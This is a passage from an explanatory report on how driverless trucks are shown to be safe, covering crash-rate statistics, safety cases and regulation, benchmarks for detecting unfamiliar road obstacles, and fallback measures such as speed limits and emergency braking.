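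Misses in successive frames are even less independent than misses by different sensors. If a detector missed 10% of frames at random, the chance of missing 16 in a row (1.6 seconds at ten frames per second) would be one in 10 quadrillion, and a run of misses would last 1.1 frames on average. The three severe misses in the PointPillars test lasted nearly six frames on average, much longer than chance alone would produce, though three cases are too few for a firm estimate.

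Engineers can estimate the chance of a lasting miss directly from whole encounters with an object, counting a thousand frames of one stopped car as a single encounter.

### What mileage can show

Driving a fleet for long enough would measure the crash rate without any of these assumptions. If events of some kind happen at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn)

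If a type of event occurs at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles with no such event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is therefore about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing none would have been less than 5%.

Aurora said in a post on 8 October 2026 that its trucks had completed more than 500,000 driverless miles since the commercial launch, according to Financial Express. The mileage alone doesn't show which kinds of crash occurred. For any kind that didn't occur, the upper bound on its rate is 3/500,000, or six per million miles.

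According to US federal statistics for recent years, about 1.7 large trucks are involved in fatal crashes for every 100 million miles large trucks travel. If there had been no fatal crash in Aurora's 500,000 miles, the upper bound on its rate would be 600 per 100 million miles, about 350 times the national rate. Such a record would be consistent with a truck much safer or much more dangerous than average.

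The table gives the distance a fleet would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than 1.7 per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes during the test | Upper bound for n miles | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 176 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 279 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 370 million |

Aurora planned to have 200 trucks by the end of 2026. If each drove 120,000 miles a year, the fleet would need more than seven years to cover 176 million miles.

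The comparison also has to be fair. The national rate covers all kinds of roads and weather and includes crashes that someone else caused. Interstates have fewer fatal crashes per mile than other roads, so a truck that drives only on interstates should have to meet a lower figure. Raw crash reports for automated vehicles also include crashes that other people caused. For example, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's account of a pickup truck whose trailer struck a stationary robotaxi in Atlanta in October 2026.

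Software updates also make crash frequency harder to estimate. By February 2026, Aurora was on its fourth software release since it began driverless operations in April 2025. That release allowed driverless trips in rain, fog and heavy wind. Bad weather had limited its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in the previous year, so the early miles provide little evidence about driving in rain. Those miles also count fully as evidence about the new software only if the changes made nothing worse.

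Mileage is much more informative about common events than rare ones. A fleet would need to drive about 24 million miles without a severe accident to show with 95% confidence that it matches the German motorway figure, but far fewer to measure how often it has minor bumps or brakes needlessly. Werling and colleagues call trying to prove the whole vehicle safe by driving alone the "approval trap". They instead combine evidence about separate components, which needs less driving but depends on correctly describing how the failures are connected.

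Companies can also start with a small deployment and expand it as evidence comes in. This limits how many people are at risk while the crash rate is still uncertain, although those who share the road with the first trucks still bear that risk. Popov and colleagues (2025) discuss statistical methods that combine earlier evidence, such as component tests, with miles driven since launch.

### Surprises too rare to count

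Unfamiliar objects are especially hard to count. The more precisely engineers define an object, the fewer examples they have. A ladder in the lane is rare, for example, and a ladder wrapped in a tarpaulin is rarer. Engineers may also never learn that a vehicle failed to detect an object if nothing hit it and nobody labelled it in the recording.

Philip Koopman, who co-wrote *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, has argued since 2018 that such surprises may have a long, heavy tail, meaning that each kind is extremely rare but there are so many kinds that together they cause a large share of the risk. If so, fixing every surprise found in testing may do little for safety. The example below uses assumed figures, with one dangerous surprise per million miles in both cases.

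| | Few kinds | Many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 10 million miles | Once in 10 billion miles |
| Surprises in 100 million test miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds found and fixed | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
| Risk removed | Nearly all | About 1% |

Testers can get an idea of which case they are in by checking how many surprises are of a new kind. If there are few kinds, new ones soon stop appearing, but if there are many, nearly every surprise after 100 million miles is still the first of its kind. Nobody knows how heavy the tail is for highway trucks, and it may differ between routes.

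Developers say they can test unexpected hazards in a simulator instead of waiting for each one to occur on the road. They can place a ladder in the lane thousands of times and vary its position, the light and the traffic. Aurora says it ran more than four million tests before clearing its fourth release. Testing by scenario also lets engineers separate how often a situation occurs from how often the system fails in it, whereas mileage combines the two.

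When Werling and colleagues assess a hazard, they include only the details that affect its consequences. The scenario "a solid obstacle blocks the lane" covers both a crate and a fallen wardrobe, and the team can estimate how often it occurs from roadside records without listing every object. The estimated chance that the vehicle fails to detect the obstacle still depends on which objects are in the test, so the long tail of rare objects remains a problem for that estimate.

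Testing factors in combination can reveal dangers that testing them one at a time misses. In an example from Werling and colleagues, engineers study how the distance at which a sensor detects a car intruding into the lane depends on that car's sideways position and angle, the automated vehicle's speed, and rain. They first change one factor at a time while keeping the others at their low setting, and after 100 runs the angle seems not to matter. They then test all 16 combinations of settings in 96 runs and find that the angle does matter.

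The data came from a formula, so the right answer is known:

y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise

Here y is the detection result, and x₁ (position), x₂ (angle) and x₃ (speed) are each set to −1 (low) or +1 (high). The two terms containing the angle cancel out at low speed, but at high speed they add up to −4x₂, a larger effect than that of any other factor. Engineers who varied the angle only at low speed would have missed this weakness.

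Neither simulation nor track testing fully answers Koopman's objection, because both contain only what someone thought to include, and a simulated ladder may be easier to detect than a real one. Both methods are much better at measuring known dangers than at finding unknown ones, so engineers have to keep looking for unknown dangers after launch, as they do under SOTIF.

### Choosing an acceptance criterion

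No calculation can determine how many crashes are acceptable. BMW used a "positive risk balance", which means that the system must cause less harm than human drivers would in the same conditions. Werling and colleagues apply it separately to injuries of different severity:

k × (system's injury rate) < (human drivers' injury rate)

The factor k is greater than 1 and provides a safety margin. In an illustrative example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours, or one every 6.7 million hours. If k is 2, the system may cause no more than one every 13.3 million hours. The method leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent.

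Oboril and colleagues suggest a larger margin, with automated vehicles 10 to 100 times better than human drivers, which means one severe accident per 1 million to 10 million hours. The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A system can beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive truck driver.

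An average can also hide an increase in risk for one group. Suppose driverless trucks halved total deaths but hit stopped motorcycles twice as often as human drivers do. They would meet an overall criterion while making the road more dangerous for motorcyclists. A developer can prevent this by setting limits for separate groups or scenarios as well as for the total, though for rare scenarios there is again too little data.

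When the estimated risk is too high, restricting the conditions in which the system drives usually reduces it the most, according to Werling and colleagues. The traffic-jam system in their example does not operate in rain. But human drivers may also crash less in the easier conditions that remain, which would make the comparison with them stricter.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

No single test can show that a driverless truck is safe enough, so developers combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the stopped motorcycle, a developer might claim that the truck avoids hitting it on a given route. Supporting claims would cover how far away the sensors detect motorcycles at night, how fast the truck drives and how well the brakes work in rain. Each claim needs evidence, and the argument should address reasons it might be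 false.

UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case should cover for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It calls for independent assessment and for monitoring in use, so the developer can correct the argument when an assumption proves wrong. The developer has to state and justify what level of risk is acceptable, since the standard does not set a maximum crash rate.

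Aurora began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after completing its safety case. The engineering firm Edge Case later spent three months reviewing the case against UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other guidance, according to Truck News' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case*. The firm examined the case's structure and a representative sample of its evidence, and concluded that the case was well structured and in line with good industry practice.

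An outside review can find gaps that the developer has overlooked. But a sound argument can still contain a wrong number, and the review did not measure how often the trucks crash. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, also sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora says he had no part in choosing the project and did not influence the findings.

### What US and UN rules require

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, such as the one for truck brakes. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Al Bayan's *شاحنات بلا سائق تغزو طرق أميركا.. والأغرب أنها «أكثر تهذيباً»*, no federal safety standard specifically covers self-driving trucks, and about 24 states allow them to run without a human operator under certain conditions. Federal law therefore sets no maximum crash rate for a driverless truck and does not require a safety case under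 UL 4600.

Texas requires companies that haul goods without a driver to obtain authorisation, according to Financial Express. They must also give the state a plan explaining how emergency crews can contact the support team and move the truck. If a failure stops the system from driving, the vehicle must be able to reach a "minimal-risk condition", for example by pulling over and stopping.

Federal regulators set a safety test when a company asks for an exemption. In October 2026, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration allowed Aurora and other operators of Level 4 trucks to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of the warning devices drivers put on the road. The agency decided that the beacons would probably be at least as safe. The exemption lasts until October 2031 and covers only the warning devices.

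Most federal oversight comes after vehicles are on the road, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride in May 2026, after crashes that all happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. This approach can correct a known weakness, but someone must first notice a pattern, which is difficult when misses are rare.

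Countries that apply UN vehicle regulations generally require an authority to approve a system before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a vehicle in its lane, and No. 171 covers driver assistance. Under No. 157, the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations, such as a car cutting in, the regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for what is preventable. Engineers therefore have a test for each scenario instead of a maximum crash rate.

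Regulation No. 157 does not cover a truck with nobody aboard. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case, pass an audit of how they manage safety, and report on how their vehicles perform in use.

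## Detecting objects the system was not trained on

A detector trained on a fixed list of classes may treat a ladder in the lane as background. Some methods for catching such objects look for anything unfamiliar, and others look for anything solid. The first kind usually gives each pixel in a camera image an anomaly score and flags the pixels that score above a threshold.

### Early benchmarks and their scores

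*Lost and Found* (2016) introduced a public data set of 112 stereo video sequences showing 37 kinds of small hazard on the road. Nine of the objects in the test set never appear in the training set. *Fishyscapes* (2019) reuses some of these images and adds others with objects pasted in digitally. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) wanted more varied real scenes and built *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. Its anomaly track has 100 images with unfamiliar objects anywhere in view, and its obstacle track has 327 images with 388 obstacles on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

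Most of the methods tested on these benchmarks were trained on Cityscapes, a data set of city streets with 19 classes, so anything outside those classes counts as unfamiliar.

The main score is average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision P against recall R as the threshold changes:

AP = ∫ P dR

Precision and recall here count pixels, not objects. Only about 0.3% of the scored pixels in the obstacle track belong to obstacles, so random guessing would give an average precision (AP) of about 0.3%.

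The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is the share of non-obstacle pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set so that it flags 95% of obstacle pixels.

The best method in Chan and colleagues' first results, maximized entropy, had an AP of 85.1% and an FPR95 of 0.8% on the obstacle track. In a typical image of two million pixels, obstacles would cover about 2,400 pixels and empty road about 780,000. When set to flag 95% of the obstacle pixels, the method would also flag 0.8% of the empty road, or more than 6,000 pixels.

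Chan and colleagues also counted objects, using the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. Maximized entropy missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, or 35%, and raised 151 false alarms, about one for every two images. At ten images a second, that would be nearly five false alarms a second before any tracking software filtered them. They counted an obstacle as missed if the flagged area overlapped it by 25% or less, so the method may have partly detected some of the 136.

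### Scoring how unfamiliar a region looks

The simplest anomaly score is 1 minus the highest probability that an ordinary network assigns to any of its known classes. If the network gives a pixel a 97% probability of being road, the pixel's score is 0.03. If it gives a ladder pixel 40% for road and less for every other class, the score is 0.60.

This method needs no examples of unfamiliar objects and adds almost no computing time. But a network can assign a 95% probability of road to a ladder, which gives a score of only 0.05. A pixel on the edge between road and pavement may score 0.5 even though the network was trained on both classes. The method's average precision on the obstacle track was only 15.7%.

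PixOOD compares image features with the training data instead. de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*:

1. A large pretrained network turns each patch of the image, 14 by 14 pixels in one version, into a list of numbers that describes its appearance.
2. For each known class, the software measures how far the patch is from the nearest of 1,000 stored examples, and how strongly a small classifier favours that class.
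3. It calculates what share of the class's training patches fit the class no better than this one.
4. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest of these shares.

Suppose an image patch showing a ladder fits "fence" best, but only 5% of the fence patches in training fitted as badly. The ladder patch then scores 0.95. PixOOD needs many ordinary driving images for training, but no examples of unfamiliar objects. Small objects are a problem because a 0.3 m crate 150 m away fills only about a third of a patch, even with the sharp truck cameras described earlier.

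*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common each combination of features is within each known class and gives rare combinations a high score. It then averages the score over whole objects outlined by a separate program, and suppresses the score where that program finds road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, these two steps raised AP from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also raised FPR95 from 2.5% to 11.0%. If the program mistook flat debris for road, the suppression would remove a correct warning.

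Other methods rebuild the image from the network's labels and compare it with the original. If the network labels a ladder as road, the rebuilt image shows plain road where the ladder was, and the difference reveals the mistake. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, point out that the extra steps make these methods slow.

### Training on stand-ins for the unknown

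Developers can also use unrelated objects in training, a method called outlier exposure. They cut objects out of a general photo collection, paste them into driving scenes and train the network to give them a high anomaly score. They hope the network will then give high scores to other objects that were not in its training data. The extra computation happens during training, so the network need not run any slower on the road.

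Shoeb and colleagues tested outlier exposure on one network. It raised the network's AP on the obstacle track from 42.7% to 81.5% and cut FPR95 from 4.3% to 1.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on the known classes by about two percentage points. That loss matters because a vehicle meets far more cars than ladders. Some newer methods avoid it by training a separate module and leaving the original network unchanged.

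A network trained on images with pasted-in objects may learn to recognise pasted objects instead of unfamiliar ones. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that such training teaches networks to detect unusual textures. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane, and its texture is familiar in both places, so such a network may miss the hazard.

Mu and colleagues therefore took objects already present in Cityscapes scenes and placed them on the road. People removed implausible results, such as floating objects, which left more than 6,000 images. Adding these to the training data raised average precision on another test, RoadAnomaly, from 92.1% to 94.1%. The network still mistakenly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains. It was also weaker on the small, isolated obstacles in Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the kind a truck most needs to detect early.

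### Finding anything solid

A vehicle can look for solid shapes without comparing them to known classes. With lidar, the software estimates the surface of the road, removes the laser points that lie on it and groups the remaining points. The software treats any large enough group in the vehicle's path as an obstacle. Lidar suits this task because it measures shape in detail and works in changing light, according to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025).

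The software must estimate the road's shape precisely. An error of 0.1 degrees in the slope shifts the estimated surface by 0.26 m at 150 m, almost the height of the 0.3 m crate. Grouping points is simple arithmetic, so detection speed depends mainly on the scan rate, which is often ten scans a second.

Stereo cameras measure distance from the difference between two views. From a camera 2.5 m above the road, the top of the crate at 150 m lines up with road 170 m away, so the software has to detect a 20 m jump in distance. The three stereo models that Ghilotti and colleagues tested on their truck data had average errors of 20 to 21 m between 150 and 250 m, so they could easily miss the crate. At 50 m the jump is about 7 m, and the best model's average error at distances up to 50 m was 2.5 m.

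An occupancy map divides the space around the vehicle into cells. A laser return marks its cell as occupied, and the cells the pulse crossed on the way count as free. Small cells need a lot of memory. Ghilotti and colleagues used a grid of 40,000 cells for UniAD, and making each cell as narrow as the crate would take nearly 700,000. They found that coarse grids erased small debris and fallen cargo.

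Some lidars also measure how fast each point is approaching, which helps to detect moving objects of any kind. But when Ghilotti and colleagues trained a model to mark moving points, the overlap between its output and the correct points fell from 32% within 50 m to 6% between 150 and 250 m.

An ordinary camera can also help detect unfamiliar objects on the road. The method in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) erases part of the road in the image, fills the gap based on its surroundings, and compares the result with the original. A difference between the two may indicate an object. The method requires the location of the road, and markings or stains can cause false alarms.

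### Describing the scene in words

Vision-language models connect pictures with text, so a small one such as CLIP can compare a region of the image with phrases like "road", "car" and "ladder". If "ladder" fits best, the software can flag the region even though the driving data contained no ladders. The method in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) works this way and needs no threshold for the anomaly score.

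The results are mixed. VL4AD, which uses a list of phrases written by people, has an AP of 92.9% on the anomaly track but only 78.7% on the obstacle track, where objects are smaller. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), language features raised AP on the anomaly track by 6.4 points over an earlier method, but the score for whole objects on the obstacle track rose only from 69.8 to 70.1.

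Larger models can answer questions about a whole scene, such as whether something ahead is dangerous. In a selected highway example from *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025), a specially trained model interpreted an SUV's brake lights as a sign of a hidden hazard and recommended slowing down, while the original model kept its speed. In low visibility, the trained model made fewer unsupported claims but was worse at identifying the actual hazard. Some of its errors at crosswalks and intersections came from misjudging how the vehicle was approaching, especially at higher speeds.

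Large models are also slow. Nearly all the strong results rely on very large or cloud-hosted models, according to *From Cloud to Edge* (2026), while vehicles need local systems with predictable response times. If a model took two seconds to respond, a truck at 60 mph would travel 54 m in that time. *Vision and Language* (2026) describes AsyncDriver, a system that lets the planner keep running at full rate while the language model updates its guidance less often, but a warning from the language model about a newly visible object still arrives late.

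### Leading results in 2025 and 2026

The best scores on the early benchmarks are now high:

| Test | Method | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | SAFe | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | LARAD | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| Fishyscapes Static | LARAD | 98.0% | 0.04% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | PixOOD | 93.6% | 0.5% |

*OoDDINO* (2025) reports almost the same AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, 93.1%, with an FPR95 of 0.06%.

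Scores are lower for whole objects than for pixels. OoDIS, a newer benchmark, labels individual objects in the older pictures, because planning and tracking need separate objects and not just flagged pixels. SAFe leads there too, with an AP of 66.7% for road obstacles when a detection must overlap the object by at least half. Methods can also rank differently by object than by pixel. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, RbA had a higher pixel AP than UNO (95.1% against 93.2%) but a much lower F1 score for objects (57% against 78%).

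SAFe's results on ISSU, a newer and larger benchmark, depend on the area searched and the training images. On one part of the test, training on Cityscapes instead of ISSU's own images lowered average precision (AP) from 87.4% to 85.8% for obstacles on the road and from 54.2% to 28.7% for anomalies anywhere in the scene.

Published scores for the same method can differ greatly. Mu and colleagues list an AP of 93.6% for PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, while Delić and colleagues list 40.6% before adding their own refinements. The two papers may have used different images or scored different parts of them.

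A method's score depends on which part of the image is counted. Lost and Found tests usually count only pixels on the road. A small version of PixOOD had an AP of 87.5% under that rule, but de Martino and colleagues found that the AP fell to 0.2% when they scored the whole image, because the method flagged so much beside the road. A vehicle can ignore everything off the road, but it then needs another program to outline the road, and it will miss any obstacle left outside that outline.

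Speed varies even more than accuracy. These times come from different computers, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Method | Time per image | Distance at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|
| SAFe | 7.7 s | 206 m |
| RbA | 0.18 s | 4.9 m |
| LARAD | 0.07 s | 1.9 m |
| PixOOD, accelerated | 0.013 s | 0.4 m |

With SAFe, a truck would pass an obstacle 150 m ahead before the software had finished processing the first image. Outlining the objects takes three-quarters of the processing time, but even without that step the truck would travel about 52 m before the software finished.

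The accelerated PixOOD processes 75 images a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle, but only after shrinking each image to 640 pixels across. Its AP of 87.5% was measured on images 2,048 pixels across. If an image from one of Ghilotti and colleagues' truck cameras were shrunk to 640 pixels across, a crate 150 m away would be little more than one pixel wide.

### How closely the tests resemble a highway

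The images in the Lost and Found dataset come from the Stuttgart area, typically from housing areas, parking lots and industrial areas, according to *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023). All of them show clear weather. The SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track includes snow and night. Chan and colleagues also collected 85 images of night and extreme weather, but left them out of their experiments because they differed too much from the rest. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) describes a later benchmark, ComsAmy, which has more varied weather and scenes.

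The obstacles in these tests are also large by highway standards. An obstacle in the SegmentMeIfYouCan track covers 0.1% of the image on average. The crate at 150 m covers about 8 by 8 pixels of a truck camera's 8.3 million, less than a hundredth of that share. The benchmark's standard scoring also discards flagged regions of fewer than 50 pixels, and the crate covers fewer than 10 after the threefold shrinking that Ghilotti and colleagues' camera models needed.

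Dashcam videos show hazards at more realistic sizes. According to *Vision and Language*, many hazards in COOOL, a benchmark of unusual hazards in such videos, are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels or hard to make out when a driver begins to react.

Studies of long-range detection mostly use familiar objects. *Towards Long-Range 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites a required detection range of more than 300 m for trucks on highways, but only 3.2% of the labelled objects in its training data were more than 150 m away. It reports experiments with training one network for objects within 100 m and another for those beyond, and with adding artificial laser points where real ones were sparse.

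Ghilotti and colleagues' truck data come much closer to highway conditions. Of the 3,828 recordings, 3,244 are from highways, at speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). About 10% were made at night, 10% in fog and 10% in rain or other precipitation. The labels cover objects up to 400 m away in 3D and up to 1,000 m away in camera images.

But debris is one of the classes the detectors learn from these recordings, so the published scores don't measure how well the detectors handle unfamiliar objects. Researchers could test that by leaving one kind of debris out of the training data and checking whether the detector still finds it. None of the benchmarks above combines unfamiliar objects, distances beyond 150 m and highway speed, so an AP of 95% can't be converted into a detection distance for a truck.

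### Whether an object needs a name

A truck needs an object's position and size, but not its class, to detect that its lane is blocked. Chan and colleagues designed their obstacle track on this principle. Anything on the road counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is familiar, partly because the boundaries between classes such as car and van are unclear.

Their results give this view some support. The method that erases and refills the road to find anything that differs from it missed 79 of the 388 obstacles. Maximized entropy, which starts from a network trained on known classes, missed 136. But the erasing method raised 580 false alarms, nearly four times as many as the 151 from maximized entropy.

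Those who want the system to recognise objects point out that many are harmless. Park's example is a truck that must distinguish a plastic bag from a crate or a shredded tyre. A bag can return laser pulses much as a solid object does, and braking hard for it endangers the vehicles behind.

Suppose a truck meets 200 bags for every concrete block. If it brakes for every shape, it brakes needlessly 200 times per block. A recognition program that dismisses 99% of the bags reduces the needless braking to two times per block. But if the program mistakes 1% of the blocks for bags, the truck drives into one block in 100. These figures are assumed, but they show that if recognition can cancel braking, the truck can hit objects it would otherwise have braked for.

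Recognizing an object also helps the system predict what it will do. Shoeb and colleagues note that avoiding an animal requires a different response from avoiding lost cargo. A lidar that measures speed can show that a deer is moving without identifying it. If the deer is standing still, the system can tell that it might run only by recognizing it.

A system may only need to recognize that several unfamiliar objects are alike. Delić and colleagues group such objects by appearance without naming them. On one benchmark, the groups scored 92% for containing a single kind of object and 72% for keeping all objects of a kind together. Engineers could later name the groups and add them to the training data, but that doesn't help the truck when it first meets the object.

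Detecting a shape early leaves time to identify it as the truck approaches and the object looks larger. The evidence therefore favours treating a solid shape as an obstacle until recognition rules it out. It is much less clear how reliably recognition can do this, because the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track counts both a stuffed toy and a tree stump as obstacles. A method can therefore score well without being able to tell a bag from a concrete block.

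## Limiting harm when detection fails

Better detectors miss fewer objects but still miss some, so engineers also have to plan for those misses. Most of the available measures have drawbacks, such as slower trips or braking when nothing is there.

### Driving within the detection distance

A vehicle can stop for any stationary object it detects if its speed suits its detection distance D. With a delay t and a braking rate a, the highest such speed is

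v = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

The table uses the loaded truck from the earlier examples, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4.7 m/s² on a dry road or 3.5 m/s² on a wet one.

| Detection distance | Speed limit, dry | Speed limit, wet |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 38 mph | 34 mph |
| 60 m | 48 mph | 42 mph |
| 90 m | 60 mph | 52 mph |
| 150 m | 79 mph | 69 mph |

UN Regulation No. 157 similarly links speed to detection, requiring a system that drives at 130 km/h (81 mph) to detect objects at least 150 m ahead, according to *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* (Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal). To stop in that distance after a half-second delay, a vehicle would have to brake at 4.9 m/s². A car can brake that hard on a dry road, but the loaded truck would fall just short.

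Detection distance also depends on the object. A truck's lidar might confirm a car at 150 m but a 0.3 m crate only at 57 m, which would limit the truck to about 47 mph. Designers have to decide which objects the speed limit should allow for, because a truck that always slowed enough for the smallest would rarely reach highway speed.

Even a partial reduction in speed helps. If the system confirms a stopped car at 60 m, a truck travelling at 60 mph hits it at 38 mph. From 55 mph the impact speed falls to 28 mph, and from 50 mph it falls to 14 mph. Lower speed helps much less if the system never detects the car, because travelling 10 mph slower then reduces the impact speed by only 10 mph.

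A slow truck creates its own danger in fast traffic. Vehicles traveling at 70 mph approach a truck doing 48 mph at a closing speed of 22 mph, compared with 5 mph for a truck doing 65 mph. More than four times as many vehicles also catch up with the slower truck each hour. A car that hits it at a closing speed of 22 mph has a delta-v of about 21 mph, but its occupants may be injured more severely than the delta-v alone would indicate if the car slides under the trailer.

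That is still much less severe than the 57 mph delta-v when the truck hits a stopped car at 60 mph. But other vehicles constantly overtake a slow truck, while stopped cars in its lane are rare, so the lower speed could cause more harm overall on some roads. An operator can avoid part of the problem by choosing slower routes, or by slowing the truck only where it can't see far ahead, such as before the crest of a hill.

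A manufacturer could limit hands-free driver assistance to speeds at which the car responds to stationary vehicles. Ford set the limit for BlueCruise well above those speeds.

### Different sensors and a separate braking channel

Adding a different kind of sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the existing sensors. Even different kinds of sensors can fail together, for example if a van hides the object or the software that combines their data discards what they detect.

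Supporters of camera-only systems argue that people drive by sight, that cameras are cheap, and that software with one kind of sensor never has to resolve conflicts between different kinds. Radar can also add errors. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a 2026 recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks. Their radar software failed to save a setting and then operated as if the radar were farther to the left than it was, so the trucks could brake for a slow or stationary object in the next lane.

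The main argument against relying on cameras alone is that the vehicle has no other sensor to measure the road ahead when glare or fog spoils the image. NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's camera-based system concerns those conditions, but it doesn't compare the cars with similar ones that have radar. The Fords in the BlueCruise crashes had radar and still hit stopped cars. For trucks, the stronger evidence comes from tests by Ghilotti and colleagues, in which lidar greatly improved 3D detection beyond 150 m. Those tests support adding lidar to a highway truck, but they provide less evidence about adding radar when the software discards its returns from stationary objects.

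Adding sensors doesn't help if one faulty program processes all their data. A separate braking channel has its own sensor, computer and power supply, so it can apply the brakes even when the main system reports an empty lane or fails at tracking or planning. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had such a channel, its factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off.

The main system and its backup still share the brakes, the tyres and the weather. Suppose the main system fails in one critical situation in 10,000, and the backup prevents 90% of the resulting crashes. The crash rate falls to one in 100,000. If half of the main system's failures come from something that also defeats the backup, such as heavy spray, the rate falls only to about one in 18,000.

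Designers can limit the second channel's false detections by letting it brake only when a collision is almost certain, but braking that late often reduces the impact speed without preventing the crash.

### Emergency braking rules for cars

AEB is the most common backup of this kind. The US standard for it, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, covers vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). The text in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets different speed ranges for different duties:

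| Duty | Speed |
|---|---|
| Warn and brake for a vehicle ahead | 6–90 mph |
| Avoid hitting a stopped vehicle if the driver does not brake | 6–50 mph |
| Avoid hitting it if the driver also brakes | 43–62 mph |
| Warn and brake for a pedestrian | 6–45 mph |

Above 50 mph, the rule's test includes pressing the brake pedal about one second after the warning, though summaries often say only that cars must avoid a collision at up to 62 mph. In both BlueCruise crashes, the driver never braked.

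Between 62 and 90 mph, NHTSA's new standard requires automatic emergency braking to "operate", but no test measures how much it slows the car. Carmakers asked NHTSA to define "operate", but it declined, as it explains in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The standard only partly addresses the circumstances of the BlueCruise crashes, although NTSB investigators wrote that it does address them. Both Fords were travelling above 70 mph at night, while the tests with a vehicle ahead take place in daylight and go no higher than 62 mph, so a car could pass them all and still fail in the same way.

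The test track is also easier than a highway. It is dry and straight, with no bridges or signs overhead and nothing within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path, so it lacks much of the clutter that makes stationary objects hard to pick out on radar. On a dry road, a car travelling at 50 mph with a 0.5-second delay and braking of 8 m/s² needs 42 m to stop. If it responds at the same distance on a wet road, where it can brake at only 5 m/s², it hits the stopped vehicle at about 30 mph.

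The compliance date is still 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts a change, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown explained in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) before the proposal came out.

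In 2024, NHTSA argued that the deadline was achievable. One car, priced below the market average, avoided hitting a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian in all but three test runs, in which it touched a braking vehicle at roughly 5 km/h or less. In tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the share of cars that avoided a stationary target in every run at 70 km/h (43 mph) also rose from 10% to 56% in one model year.

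Carmakers replied that one car passing most of its tests doesn't show that every car can pass every time. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025, and the court has paused the case. The group says it is unrealistic to require cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

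NHTSA's newer tests partly support the carmakers. Preliminary results for 2025 models show that AEB still has trouble at high speed and in low light, CollisionWeek reports. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. NHTSA had estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

### No emergency braking rule for heavy trucks

The United States has no equivalent standard for heavy trucks. NHTSA and FMCSA's *Heavy Vehicle Automatic Emergency Braking; AEB Test Devices* (2023) proposed one for vehicles above 10,000 pounds. It would have required AEB to work at speeds from about 6 to 50 mph, according to *Comment period opens for automatic emergency braking proposal*. Heavy vehicles rear-end other vehicles in about 60,000 crashes a year, and NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent 19,118 crashes and save 155 lives a year.

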